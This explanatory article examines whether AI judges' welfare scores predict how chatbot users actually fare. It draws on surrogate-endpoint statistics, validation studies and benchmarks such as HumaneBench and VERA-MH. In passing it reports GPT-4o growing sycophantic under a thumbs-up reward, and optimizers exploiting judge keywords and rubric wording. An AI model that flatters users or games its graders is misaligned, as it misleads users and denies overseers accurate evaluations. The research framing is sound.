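# Do AI judges' verdicts on user welfare predict how users fare?

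## What AI judges of user welfare do

An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's replies against written criteria, known as a rubric. Developers and researchers use AI judges to grade code, summaries and factual answers because a judge can score thousands of texts in the time a person needs to score a few. They also use judges for a harder task, assessing whether a chatbot's reply is good for the person who receives it. The resulting score or label is a welfare verdict. A reply serves someone's long-term interests only if it leaves that person's life better, or at least no worse. The evidence for this comes from outcomes, which researchers can measure after the conversation, such as how lonely the person is four weeks later. Researchers can find out whether welfare verdicts predict outcomes only by testing it, and a judge can be in use for years without such a test.

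Developers turned to these judges partly because the signal they had relied on before, approval, had proved unreliable. Chatbot makers train their models on human preferences: raters compare two replies and pick the one they like better, and training makes similar replies more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for chatbots built around long-term well-being, grant that this works when success is immediately clear, as with code that runs. It works less well for someone who wants advice about a marriage, where the welcome answer and the useful one often differ. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' published rules, cites an example from April 2025. In an update to its GPT-4o model, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the model became more sycophantic,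 agreeing with users and flattering them without good reason. A welfare judge assesses whether a reply was good for the user rather than whether the user liked it, and still returns an answer within seconds.

### From a conversation to a score

In a hypothetical case, a user who has been lonely for a few months writes to a chatbot at 1 a.m. about a breakup. Reply A comforts the user, asks how the couple met and offers to keep talking for as long as they like. Reply B is just as comforting and suggests calling a friend. A developer wants to know which reply is better for the user.

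The developer starts by writing a rubric. "Good for the user" is too vague for a model to apply consistently, so the rubric lists features that a reader could find on the page. A rubric for this case might score replies from 1 to 10, with high marks for being warm and pointing the user towards other people, and low marks for prolonging the chat for its own sake or encouraging the user to rely on the chatbot alone. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to good practice with AI judges, advises developers to record what their criteria miss and whose values those criteria reflect. This matters here because anyone who writes such a rubric has already decided that a friend is better company than a chatbot for a lonely person in the middle of the night. That may well be true, but the judge applies the assumption without testing it.

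The developer next chooses the text for the judge to grade. It may be a single message with its reply, a log of a real chat, or a simulated conversation in which another model plays the user, as in MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. The developer then writes a prompt. Chehbouni and colleagues say it usually contains a role for the judge, instructions, the criteria and their definitions, the text itself, the required output format, and sometimes reference answers. The judge has only this prompt and general patterns learned in training to go on. If the user never mentioned friends, the judge scores a suggestion to call one without knowing whether the user has any.

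The judge model then produces a short justification and a number. Here it gives reply A a 4 and reply B an 8. Other judges return a pass or a fail, a choice between two replies, or a separate score for each criterion. The same prompt can yield 7 on one run and 8 on the next, so careful developers run the judge several times, or run several different models, and average the results.

Before relying on a judge, developers usually try different models and prompt wordings, choose a version, and report how well its scores correlate with a reference measure. For a welfare judge, that measure is in most cases human ratings of the same conversations. This tuning therefore brings the judge closer to what people think of a text when they read it, and developers can do it without contacting the users who had the conversations.

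### Where the scores go

Developers can use a judge's scores to train the chatbot. In one common method, the chatbot generates several replies to the same message, the judge scores each one, and the training step makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. With A at 4 and B at 8, the average is 6, so A is two points below it and B two above. One step changes almost nothing, but over many thousands of messages the chatbot learns to mention friends, even to people whose situations never came up in training. If the judge had preferred A, the chatbot would have learned the opposite habit just as readily.

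Developers also use judges to compare versions of a chatbot before release. They give the old and new versions the same messages and count how often each version's replies fall short of the rubric. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced such benchmarks for mental health and for emotional reliance on the chatbot, and compared an August version of the model with one deployed on 3 October. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on the update, and reported 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behavior. This is a large improvement in replies, but users could have gained a lot, a little or nothing from it.

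The remaining use is monitoring, in which a company runs a judge on a sample of live conversations and tracks the share it flags each week. If that share jumps after an update, engineers have a reason to investigate. Monitoring has an advantage over the other uses because the conversations come from real people going through real breakups. But as with the other uses, the record normally ends at the user's last message, so it doesn't show how they fared afterward.

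### Where the criteria come from

The largest developers publish long documents on how their models should behave, which are a natural starting point for a rubric. Anthropic's document, which it calls a constitution, governs its Claude models. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, including to rank responses, as a judge does. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, ask the model to attend to users' well-being by "giving appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user". They warn against fostering reliance that is not in the person's genuine interest, but accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. In their example, which is close to the breakup case, someone relies on Claude for emotional support, and Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person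 having other good sources of support. A judge whose rubric came from this passage would readily prefer reply B.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized it around five values. The model should stay true to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, help people choose and act for themselves, and act with care. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following the relevant social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). On users' longer-term interests, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI faults a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and imagines a user who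 might, on reflection, come to see that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments". The model may raise such considerations, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

The two companies' wordings overlap a good deal, but a researcher would collect different data for each. "Long-term flourishing" concerns how the person's life goes, which a loneliness questionnaire can partly measure. What someone would endorse after thinking it over concerns regret, and the obvious way to learn about that is to go back and ask. A user might call the friend, feel less lonely as a result, and still wish the chatbot had not interfered.

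Two public tests have turned ideas like these into rubrics that anyone can inspect. HumaneBench, which the group Building Humane Technology released in November 2025, puts about 800 scenarios to popular chatbots. In one, a teenager asks about skipping meals to lose weight; in another, someone in a toxic relationship wonders whether they are overreacting. The rubric covers eight principles, including respect for the user's attention, healthy relationships and long-term well-being. People first scored a batch of replies by hand to check the judging, and three models from different companies then scored the rest. The group tested each chatbot with its ordinary settings, with an instruction to put the user's well-being first, and with an instruction to disregard it. The last instruction was enough to turn most of the chatbots harmful, which is useful to know whether or not the judges' scores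 predict outcomes such as loneliness.

The Flourishing AI Benchmark comes from Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organizations. It has 1,229 questions across seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have a correct answer. For the open-ended ones, AI judges score the reply against a rubric for each area it touches. Gloo combines the scores with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when scores are uneven. With two areas, a chatbot that scores 90 in one and 40 in the other gets 60, the square root of 90 × 40, where an ordinary average would give 65. This method assumes that doing well in one area of life does not make up for doing badly in another, a view many philosophers would accept. But the scores rate answers to test questions, and neither benchmark tracks what happens to users afterward.

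### What researchers measure afterwards

Studies that follow users rely mostly on short questionnaires, often the same few. For instance, the trial in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) measured loneliness, social ties, emotional dependence and problematic use.

| Questionnaire | What people report | Range | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
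| UCLA-8, also called ULS-8 (loneliness) | How often they feel isolated, left out or short of companionship; eight items | 8 to 32, or an average from 1 to 4 | Lower |
| Lubben-6 (social ties) | How many relatives and friends they hear from monthly, can confide in and could call on for help; six items | 0 to 30, or an average from 0 to 5 | Higher |
| PHQ-8 (depression) | How often in the past two weeks they had symptoms such as low mood, loss of interest or poor sleep; eight items | 0 to 24 | Lower |
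| WHO-5 (well-being) | How much of the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life; five items | 0 to 25, usually multiplied by four to give 0 to 100 | Higher |
| Emotional dependence | How far they feel a need for the chatbot and distress at being parted from it | Often an average from 1 to 5 | Lower |
| Problematic use | Signs of compulsive use, such as failed attempts to cut down or neglect of other things | Often an average from 1 to 5 | Lower |

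Clinicians commonly take a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more as a sign of probable depression, and a Lubben-6 score below 12 as a sign of isolation risk. A WHO-5 score of 50 or less out of 100 usually prompts a closer look for depression. The scales in the last two rows of the table are less settled, because researchers adapted them to chatbots only recently and different teams use different versions.

The UCLA-8 measures how lonely people feel, while the Lubben-6 is closer to a count of their friends and relatives. Someone with a dozen relatives nearby can still feel alone, and someone with only two friends can be content. A chatbot might make a user feel less lonely while their social circle shrinks, which is roughly what critics of reply A fear. All six measures also depend on people describing themselves accurately, and those with an entrenched habit may be especially unlikely to report it.

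A researcher could use these measures to check the gap between the judge's scores of 4 and 8. They could recruit a thousand lonely people who write to a chatbot at night about a breakup, then randomly assign half to a chatbot that habitually responds like reply A and half to one that habitually responds like reply B. The trial would run for a month, since one message on one night would hardly change someone's score on an eight-item questionnaire. If the judge's preference is right, the people with chatbot B should end the month, on average, less lonely on the UCLA-8, with more people to turn to on the Lubben-6, and less dependent on the chatbot. Their PHQ-8 and WHO-5 scores should be no worse than those of the people with chatbot A.

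That happens only if the user takes up the suggestion, the friend picks up and is kind, and the contact does more good than another hour of chat would have done. A user with nobody to ring might take reply B for a polite goodbye and lie awake until morning. Another might talk to chatbot A until two, calm down, sleep, and ring a sister the next day unprompted. The measures could also disagree. If the people on chatbot B were less dependent but more depressed, whether the verdict was right would depend on how much weight each result deserves. The rubric also doesn't specify how points on the judge's scale correspond to changes in these measures. Four points might go with two points on the UCLA-8, or with a tenth of a point, which no user would notice.

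## What it means for a judge's score to predict welfare

A developer who says that a judge's scores predict welfare could mean any of three things. The reply-level claim is that a better-scored reply helps its reader more than a worse-scored reply to the same message would have. The user-level claim is that people who receive better-scored replies fare better than people who receive worse-scored ones. The model-level claim is that model variants (versions of a chatbot that differ in training, prompt or settings) with higher average scores leave their users better off.

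Developers rely on these claims for different purposes. Training that chooses among several replies to one message depends on the reply-level claim. A company that uses low scores to find users in trouble needs only the user-level claim, which can be true even if the replies make no difference to anyone. A team deciding which of two versions to release needs the model-level claim. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a statistical paper from the music-streaming company Spotify, Schultzberg (2026) argues that the usual evidence for AI judges, their agreement with human raters, does not support that last decision. Schultzberg also proves that a score can pass a demanding test among the users within every experiment and still give no information about which product changes help, and that the reverse can also happen.

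### How better-scored users can end up lonelier

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are lonely and half are not. Lonely users often mention being alone, which gives the chatbot a chance to suggest calling a friend and get a high score from the judge. The others mostly ask about recipes and spreadsheets, so the chatbot seldom has that chance. After a month, all the users fill in the UCLA-8 loneliness questionnaire, scored here as an average from 1 to 4.

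| Users | Share with high-scored replies | Loneliness, high-scored replies | Loneliness, low-scored replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely half | 70% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Other half | 30% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Everyone | 50% | 2.60 | 2.30 |

Every user who received high-scored replies ended the month 0.1 less lonely than they otherwise would have. Yet their average loneliness is 0.7 × 2.9 + 0.3 × 1.9 = 2.60, while the average for users who received low-scored replies is 0.3 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 2.0 = 2.30. A researcher who compared the two averages would conclude that the judge gives high scores to replies that make people lonelier.

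This is confounding, because a third factor, how lonely people were to begin with, affects both the score and the outcome. The share of lonely people is 40 percentage points higher among the high-scored users, and lonely people are one point higher on the scale, which adds 0.40 to the gap. The replies reduce it by 0.10, leaving 0.30. If the replies had been assigned at random, half of each group would have been lonely, and the high-scored users would have done better, averaging 2.40 against 2.50 for the others.

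So in this example the reply-level claim is true and the user-level claim is false. The model-level claim is also true for a new variant that gives everyone high-scored replies and changes nothing else, because that variant would lower average loneliness from 2.45 to 2.40.

Confounding can also make a judge look better than it is. People with steady jobs and plenty of friends may write calm, detailed messages, and such messages may draw better replies. Scores and well-being would then rise together even if the replies had no effect. A researcher who measured loneliness at the start could compare users who were equally lonely, which would recover the true 0.1 in the example above. This method corrects only for differences that the researcher measured.

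The model-level claim can fail while the other two hold. Suppose a user's loneliness after a month is 3.0, minus 0.05 for each point in the average score of the replies they receive, plus 0.005 for each minute they spend chatting per day. The old variant averages a score of 5 and 20 minutes a day, which gives 3.0 − 0.25 + 0.10 = 2.85. The new variant is better on every reply, averaging 7, but it is so pleasant that people use it for an hour a day, which gives 3.0 − 0.35 + 0.30 = 2.95. Among people who chat for the same amount of time, those who receive higher-scored replies are less lonely, but the new variant still leaves its users lonelier. A judge that is given one reply at a time has no information about the extra 40 minutes.

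### Surrogate endpoints

Waiting to see whether patients survive can take years, so medical trials often use a surrogate endpoint, an early and easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. When an AI judge's welfare verdict is used to choose between chatbots, it is a surrogate endpoint for how users fare.

The best-known failure involved two heart drugs, encainide and flecainide, which suppressed premature heartbeats but increased deaths. Heart attack survivors with frequent premature beats were more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the investigators tried drugs of this kind on 2,309 patients, then randomized to a drug or a placebo only the 1,727 whose premature beats had responded. Over an average of ten months, 56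 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, against 22 of the 725 on matching placebos, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, according to the medical digest Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%).

The drugs had reduced premature beats, the surrogate, in every patient who entered the comparison. People with premature beats were at higher risk, so the equivalent of the user-level claim was sound, but suppressing the beats with these drugs more than doubled the death rate. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment does harm even though it improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes.

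In the year of that report, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set out what a surrogate would have to satisfy before anyone could trust it. A test that finds no difference between treatments on the surrogate should also be a valid test for no difference on the true outcome. The core of the working condition can be written as

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate, Z is the treatment a person received, and f(T | S) is the probability distribution of T among people with a given value of S. In words, once the surrogate is known, knowing the treatment adds nothing to the forecast. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome in the first place.

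For a judge, Z is the model variant and S is the user's average score. Among all users whose replies average 7, outcomes should look the same whichever variant they used. This condition fails in the chatting-time example. A user of the old variant with a score of 7 and the usual 20 minutes a day ends with a loneliness of 2.75, while a user of the new one with the same score and the usual hour ends at 2.95. The variant affects loneliness through chatting time, which the score doesn't capture.

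Prentice also pointed out that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease when researchers compare two drugs that lower blood pressure, but it would be a poor surrogate when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a judge's scores might be a fair guide for comparing two system prompts that differ in tone, but useless for deciding whether to give the chatbot a memory or a voice.

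### From patients to trials

Prentice's condition is hard to verify because a study that finds no leftover effect of treatment may have been too small to detect one. Other statisticians proposed calculating the proportion of a treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) tried this on two large ovarian cancer trials in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* and got 1.34, though a true proportion cannot exceed 1. They suggested pooling many randomized trials and separately checking whether the surrogate is associated with the outcome in individual patients and whether the treatment's effect on the surrogate is associated with its effect on the outcome across trials.

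The answer to the second is the trial-level R-squared. Each trial i yields an estimate αᵢ of the effect on the surrogate and βᵢ of the effect on the outcome. In its simplest form,

R² = Cov(α, β)² / (Var(α) × Var(β))

which is the share of the variation in true effects on the outcome that a straight line drawn from the effects on the surrogate would account for. It runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer compares four new variants with the current chatbot and finds that they raise the average score by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. If they lower loneliness by 0.02, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.08 respectively, R² is 0.90, and a developer could forecast a fifth variant from its score with some confidence. If the same four reductions come in the order 0.05, 0.02, 0.08, 0.05, R² is 0.10. All four variants still helped, but their scores give little idea of which helped most. (Four comparisons would be far too few in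 practice.)

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates from breast cancer research, one of each kind. The first is whether any tumor can be found after drug treatment given before surgery. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no remaining tumor had less than half the risk of a relapse or similar event at any given time (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But R² between trials was 0.03, so treatments that cleared more tumors did not reliably prevent more relapses. The second surrogate is the time patients live free of disease after surgery, used in place of overall survival. In eight trials of drugs for one subtype of breast cancer, with 21,480 patients, its correlation with overall survival was 0.90 in individual patients, and R² between trials was 0.85. Both surrogates would have seemed promising from the patient-level figures alone.

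Buyse and colleagues explain such gaps partly by confounding and by effects that bypass the surrogate, as in the two chatbot examples. People also react to the surrogate. Doctors who see that a tumor has survived give stronger treatment after surgery, so patients given the weaker drug catch up. Chatbot users might also make up for a bad reply. Someone who gets a cold, low-scoring reply at 1 a.m. may call a sister instead and be no worse off at the end of the month.

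Noise creates the opposite problem by making a good surrogate look bad. Schultzberg gives the example of a customer-support chatbot for which the true R² is 0.6. Measurement error in the scores multiplies the observed R² by 0.8, and error in the outcomes multiplies it by 0.5, so the developer's records show only 0.24. Subtracting the known error corrects for this. But R² can also be low because the relationship is weak. When Schultzberg applied the method to 183 changes from the Upworthy Research Archive, a collection of headline experiments, the relationship was weak even though both scores and outcomes had been measured precisely, and under the decision rule every change needed a live test.

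### Combining several early measures

A single early measure may miss part of the effect, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a forecast of the late outcome. They first estimate the expected late outcome for each combination of early measures and background characteristics, using a data set that has both the early measures and the late outcome. Then they compute the forecast for everyone in a randomized trial that has the early measures but not the late outcome, and compare the average forecast between the two arms.

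The calculation is short when the relationships are linear. In the chatting-time example, each point of score is associated with 0.05 less loneliness and each daily minute of use with 0.005 more. The new variant raises the score by 2 points and daily use by 40 minutes, so the index forecasts a change in loneliness of −0.10 + 0.20 = +0.10. A developer could have forecast this harm, which the score missed, in the first week.

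The method rests on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** within the trial, who gets which treatment is as good as random once background characteristics are taken into account. A randomized trial secures this by design.
- **Surrogacy:** this is Prentice's condition, applied to the early measures together with those characteristics. The treatment has no further bearing on the outcome.
- **Comparability:** people with the same early measures and background have the same distribution of outcomes in both data sets.

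Athey and colleagues tested the idea on a job-training program in California that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and forecast them using data from Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Six quarters of records on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to come close to the actual nine-year effect. That is encouraging, but early employment is much the same thing as later employment. A judge's score is an opinion about a text, which is less closely related to a user's later answers on a loneliness questionnaire.

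Confounding can also affect the data set used to fit the index. If the index were fitted to the two groups of users above, with no record of how lonely they were at the start, it would treat high-scored replies as adding 0.30 to loneliness and would forecast harm from a variant that helps. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes more generally that a hidden factor like this can spoil the forecast even when the early measures carry the treatment's whole effect. Athey and colleagues prove that their assumptions cannot be tested with the two data sets alone, so detecting the problem requires following at least some trial participants to the end.

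Online platforms have made more of these comparisons than anyone. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from platforms such as Netflix and Pinterest, who largely agreed that an effect seen early seldom changes sign later. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision at two weeks would have matched the one at two months 95% of the time. This supports using early measures, but the early measure was usually the late outcome itself, taken sooner. For chatbots, the equivalent is a loneliness questionnaire that a developer could send users after one week, rather than a judge's score. Reversals were also concentrated among changes to content quality, which is close to what welfare rubrics grade. When Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random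 group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years.

### Why training can break a valid score

A surrogate can lose its validity even when no one is optimizing for it. In advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease progressed once predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments had become available to patients whose disease progressed, so progression no longer determined how long they lived.

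A judge's score is less likely to keep predicting welfare when a chatbot is trained to raise it, because training reinforces whatever earns points. In the replies that chatbots write today, suggesting that the user call a friend may tend to go with having read the message closely. A rubric that rewards the suggestion can then predict outcomes, even though it is the close reading that helps the user. But the suggestion earns points with or without close reading, and it is easier to learn. After enough training, it appears in every reply, including replies to someone whose only friend has just died.

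*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) records a case of this with computer code. A judge was sensitive to certain keywords, and an automatic optimizer began exploiting them without any hint, because copying the words was easier than writing precisely. Rewording the rubric gave little protection. In six rounds of adjusting a code-quality judge against 54 expert-labeled repositories, only making the judge write its reasons before its score raised accuracy past its plateau. *RubricArmor* (2026), which tries to repair rubrics before training starts, cites similar findings from other work: past a certain point, raising a learned score lowers the quality it was meant to track, and models learn to satisfy a rubric's literal wording while their answers get worse overall.

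An average measure of agreement can hide the weakness. Suppose a judge gives a perfect score to 10 out of 1,000 ordinary replies and is wrong about all ten. Its agreement with experts over the full thousand barely drops. Training then makes the chatbot's replies resemble those ten, and soon the judge is wrong about most of what the chatbot writes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes this argument and finds that the score's accuracy among the best replies is what counts in training.

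The judge's errors can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good replies and 10% of bad ones, and the old variant gives good replies 60% of the time. The judge passes 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the old variant's replies. The new variant gives good replies only 50% of the time, but its bad replies look better, and the judge passes 40% of them. Its pass rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%, so the score rises by seven points even though the share of good replies falls by ten. If the judge had been equally accurate on both variants, the new one's pass rate would have been 50%, and the score would have fallen by eight points, which is close to the true drop. Grading more replies does not help, as Schultzberg notes, because it only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

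People can also make a surrogate unreliable. In a workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe, one participant gave the example of a platform that finds that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the platform starts sending everyone a notification on day 7, activity that day rises and no longer predicts activity on day 60 as it did before.

The best way to tell whether a judge's scores still predict welfare is to keep checking them against how users fare. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a small sample scored both ways to convert a judge's scores into a more expensive measure of quality, then check the conversion on a fresh sample from each new variant of the chatbot. On 4,961 real user prompts, the conversion stayed accurate for a near-copy of the original chatbot, a stronger model and a version with a reworked prompt. It failed for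 a deliberately unhelpful version, and the check detected the failure. The more expensive measure was the opinion of another model, GPT-5, so the experiment shows that such a check can work, but not that either score predicts how users fare. To check predictions of welfare, researchers would have to contact a fresh sample of each variant's users weeks later.

If a company releases high-scoring variants based on the score alone, it stops collecting outcomes for those variants and may never learn that the scores no longer predict welfare. Schultzberg recommends sending a random fraction of these variants to a live test anyway. Changes to the judge need checking as much as changes to the chatbot. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Meta tool that lets people steer their feeds, treats a validation as covering one combination of model version, prompt, rubric and cutoff,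 so a judge that has moved to a newer model needs validating again.

### Forecast or appraisal

Some people would object that a welfare verdict is meant to assess the chatbot's conduct, not to forecast how the user will fare. On this view, the judge assesses whether the chatbot was honest, respected the user's right to choose and refrained from manipulation. In the same way, a doctor who examines a patient carefully, explains the options honestly and leaves the choice to the patient has acted well, even if the patient then dies.

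Chehbouni and colleagues define a score as valid when it can be interpreted as the concept it was designed to measure, so if that concept is honesty, a loneliness questionnaire is the wrong test. Suppose users of an honest chatbot ended a trial slightly lonelier than users of a flattering one. Few people would conclude that the judge had been mistaken about which chatbot was honest, and many would still prefer the honest one. The same applies to much of what developers ask of their models. OpenAI's rule against treating a user's predicted decision as already made would be a good one whether or not it improved anyone's mood. To test a judge that checks for compliance with such a rule, developers need to compare its verdicts with those of people who can recognize a breach when they read one, which they can do the same day.

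Many rubrics go further and consider the user's long-term interests. HumaneBench has a principle about long-term well-being, and Anthropic's constitution refers to the user's long-term flourishing. A verdict that a reply serves someone's long-term interests is partly a prediction, and it can turn out to be wrong. The verdict could instead mean only that the reply was sensible given what the chatbot knew at the time, as with the doctor. That reading is fair for a single user, whose friend may happen not to pick up the phone, but over ten thousand users the luck evens out. If doctors' careful advice left patients worse off year after year than some alternative, the profession would change its view of what careful advice is. Rubrics for sensible replies should be revised in light of the same kind of evidence.

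A developer can score the two kinds of criteria separately. Experts can check the items on honesty and choice against the text, but checking the items on reliance, relationships and long-term interests requires data on outcomes. With a single combined score, a variant might gain its two extra points entirely from being more honest, and finding no change in loneliness would then be no evidence against the judge. Even with separate scores, the developer should still examine the effects of using the appraisals of conduct. Chehbouni and colleagues cite the measurement theorist Samuel Messick's view that validating a test includes examining the consequences of using it, and training a chatbot on appraisals of its conduct will change how it treats many users, including lonely ones.

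## Judges checked against experts and against users' immediate reactions

Developers compare a welfare judge's scores with human ratings, mainly from experts or users. Some ask experts, such as clinicians, to apply the judge's rubric. Others rely on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a survey answer about whether a reply helped.

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same label. It flatters raters who use one label most of the time, since they will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

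κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matches and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, cites a judge that matched experts' labels 80% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.59. That implies they would have matched about 51% of the time by chance. Krippendorff's alpha similarly measures agreement among more than two raters, and researchers often treat an alpha of 0.7 as the minimum for reliable ratings.

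### Agreement with experts

VERA-MH, developed at the mental health company Spring Health, is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. In one of the more thorough checks of an AI judge, Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared VERA-MH's judge with six of the company's clinicians (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*). They had language models play ten fictional users, whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate, in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians independently rated each conversation on five points: whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the limits of what an AI should do. The judge then rated the conversations on the same points.

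The six clinicians agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.77. The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with their majority verdict at 0.81, and three other models in the same role scored between 0.77 and 0.82. A majority verdict is easier to match than individual ratings because it cancels out many individual mistakes. When Bentley and colleagues counted the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76, so on this rubric the judge was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with each other. All six clinicians worked for one employer and had trained on the form together, so outside clinicians might well agree less.

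The judges did worse in some areas than they did overall. Depending on the model, they missed 15% to 23% of the behavior that a majority of clinicians had labeled as having high potential for harm. GPT-4o's agreement with the majority was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. That gap is uncertain because there were only 30 conversations for each chatbot, but uneven error rates like this can reverse a comparison between two model variants. The clinicians disagreed with each other in 25% of comparisons overall and in 34% of those about guiding users to human care, the item closest to suggesting that a lonely user call a friend. Their most common disagreement was also the most extreme, with one clinician choosing "best practice" and another "high potential for harm".

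A study of psychosis produced more mixed results. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) took 16 published case descriptions of patients with delusions or hallucinations, had a model rewrite them as messages to a chatbot, and collected replies from four chatbots. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates the delusion. Two people applied these to all 64 replies, making 448 judgments each, and agreed at a kappa of 0.80. They then settled their differences to create a reference set. Gemini, the best of the three AI judges, agreed with that set at a kappa of 0.75, and the other two reached 0.68 and 0.56. A majority vote of all three, which the paper calls a "jury", reached 0.74, so adding the weaker judges did not improve agreement.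 The two human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so these scores measure how closely a judge's reading of the criteria matches that of careful lay people.

Agreement also varied widely between criteria. The jury scored 0.97 on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. A referral is easy to see in the reply, but recognizing an embellishment requires judging what the person already believed and what the reply added.

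ImpactBench has a much wider scope, with more than 800 criteria covering areas such as learning, health and relationships. MIT Media Lab reports that its experts agreed with 80.5% of the judge's verdicts they assessed and disagreed with 6.9%. They were reviewing verdicts already given, which may have nudged them towards agreement. In a tougher check, a panel of outside experts in psychology, communication and human-AI interaction gave 297 ratings on 18 of the criteria. The panel's majority matched the judge in 83.3% of cases (kappa 0.67). But the panelists' agreement with one another ranged from an alpha of 0.54 on some criteria down to 0.12 on others. At 0.12, another equally qualified panel could easily have reached a different majority verdict.

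OpenAI had clinicians check its October 2025 update, which it said cut undesired responses by 65 to 80%. According to its announcement, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, they reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, they found 42% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's automated test rated 97% of the new model's replies in such conversations acceptable, compared with 50% for the August version of GPT-5. These two results have different baselines, so they don't show how closely the automated test matches the clinicians' judgments. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. If they were choosing between two labels and used each equally often, 74% agreement would be a kappa of 0.48.

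Li and colleagues found 134 healthcare studies, published between January 2023 and February 2026, that used AI judges. Median raw agreement with experts was 0.83 across 13 studies, median kappa was 0.78 across ten, and the median correlation between judges' and experts' scores was 0.69 across 13. Judges did best on narrow tasks, such as checking facts in a hospital summary. Agreement was among the lowest for counseling, where one judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with experts' ratings of replies. Results also depended heavily on the reference standard. One judge's agreement was 0.83 when a match with any one expert counted, but 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

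*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest mental health comparison. Three experts with psychiatric training and four AI judges rated replies to 1,000 requests for support. Each request had one reply from a human and nine from language models, and the raters scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. Badawi and colleagues then averaged each model's scores and checked whether judges and experts ranked the models alike, which is the comparison that matters to a team choosing between model variants. The rankings were largely alike for guidance and informativeness, with consistency between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Consistency on safety was between 0.26 and 0.69, depending on the judge, possibly in part because the experts rated every model as fairly safe, from 4.46 to 4.96, which left little difference for a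 judge to detect.

Judges also gave higher marks for empathy than the experts did, by between 0.58 and 0.82 points. A constant excess like this doesn't affect a comparison of which of two models is more empathetic, but it matters when a developer sets a pass mark. As a judge, GPT-4o gave an average empathy score of 4.78, while the experts gave the same models 3.96. If the pass mark were 4, models that the experts scored below it would pass comfortably.

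### Facts that neither judge nor expert has

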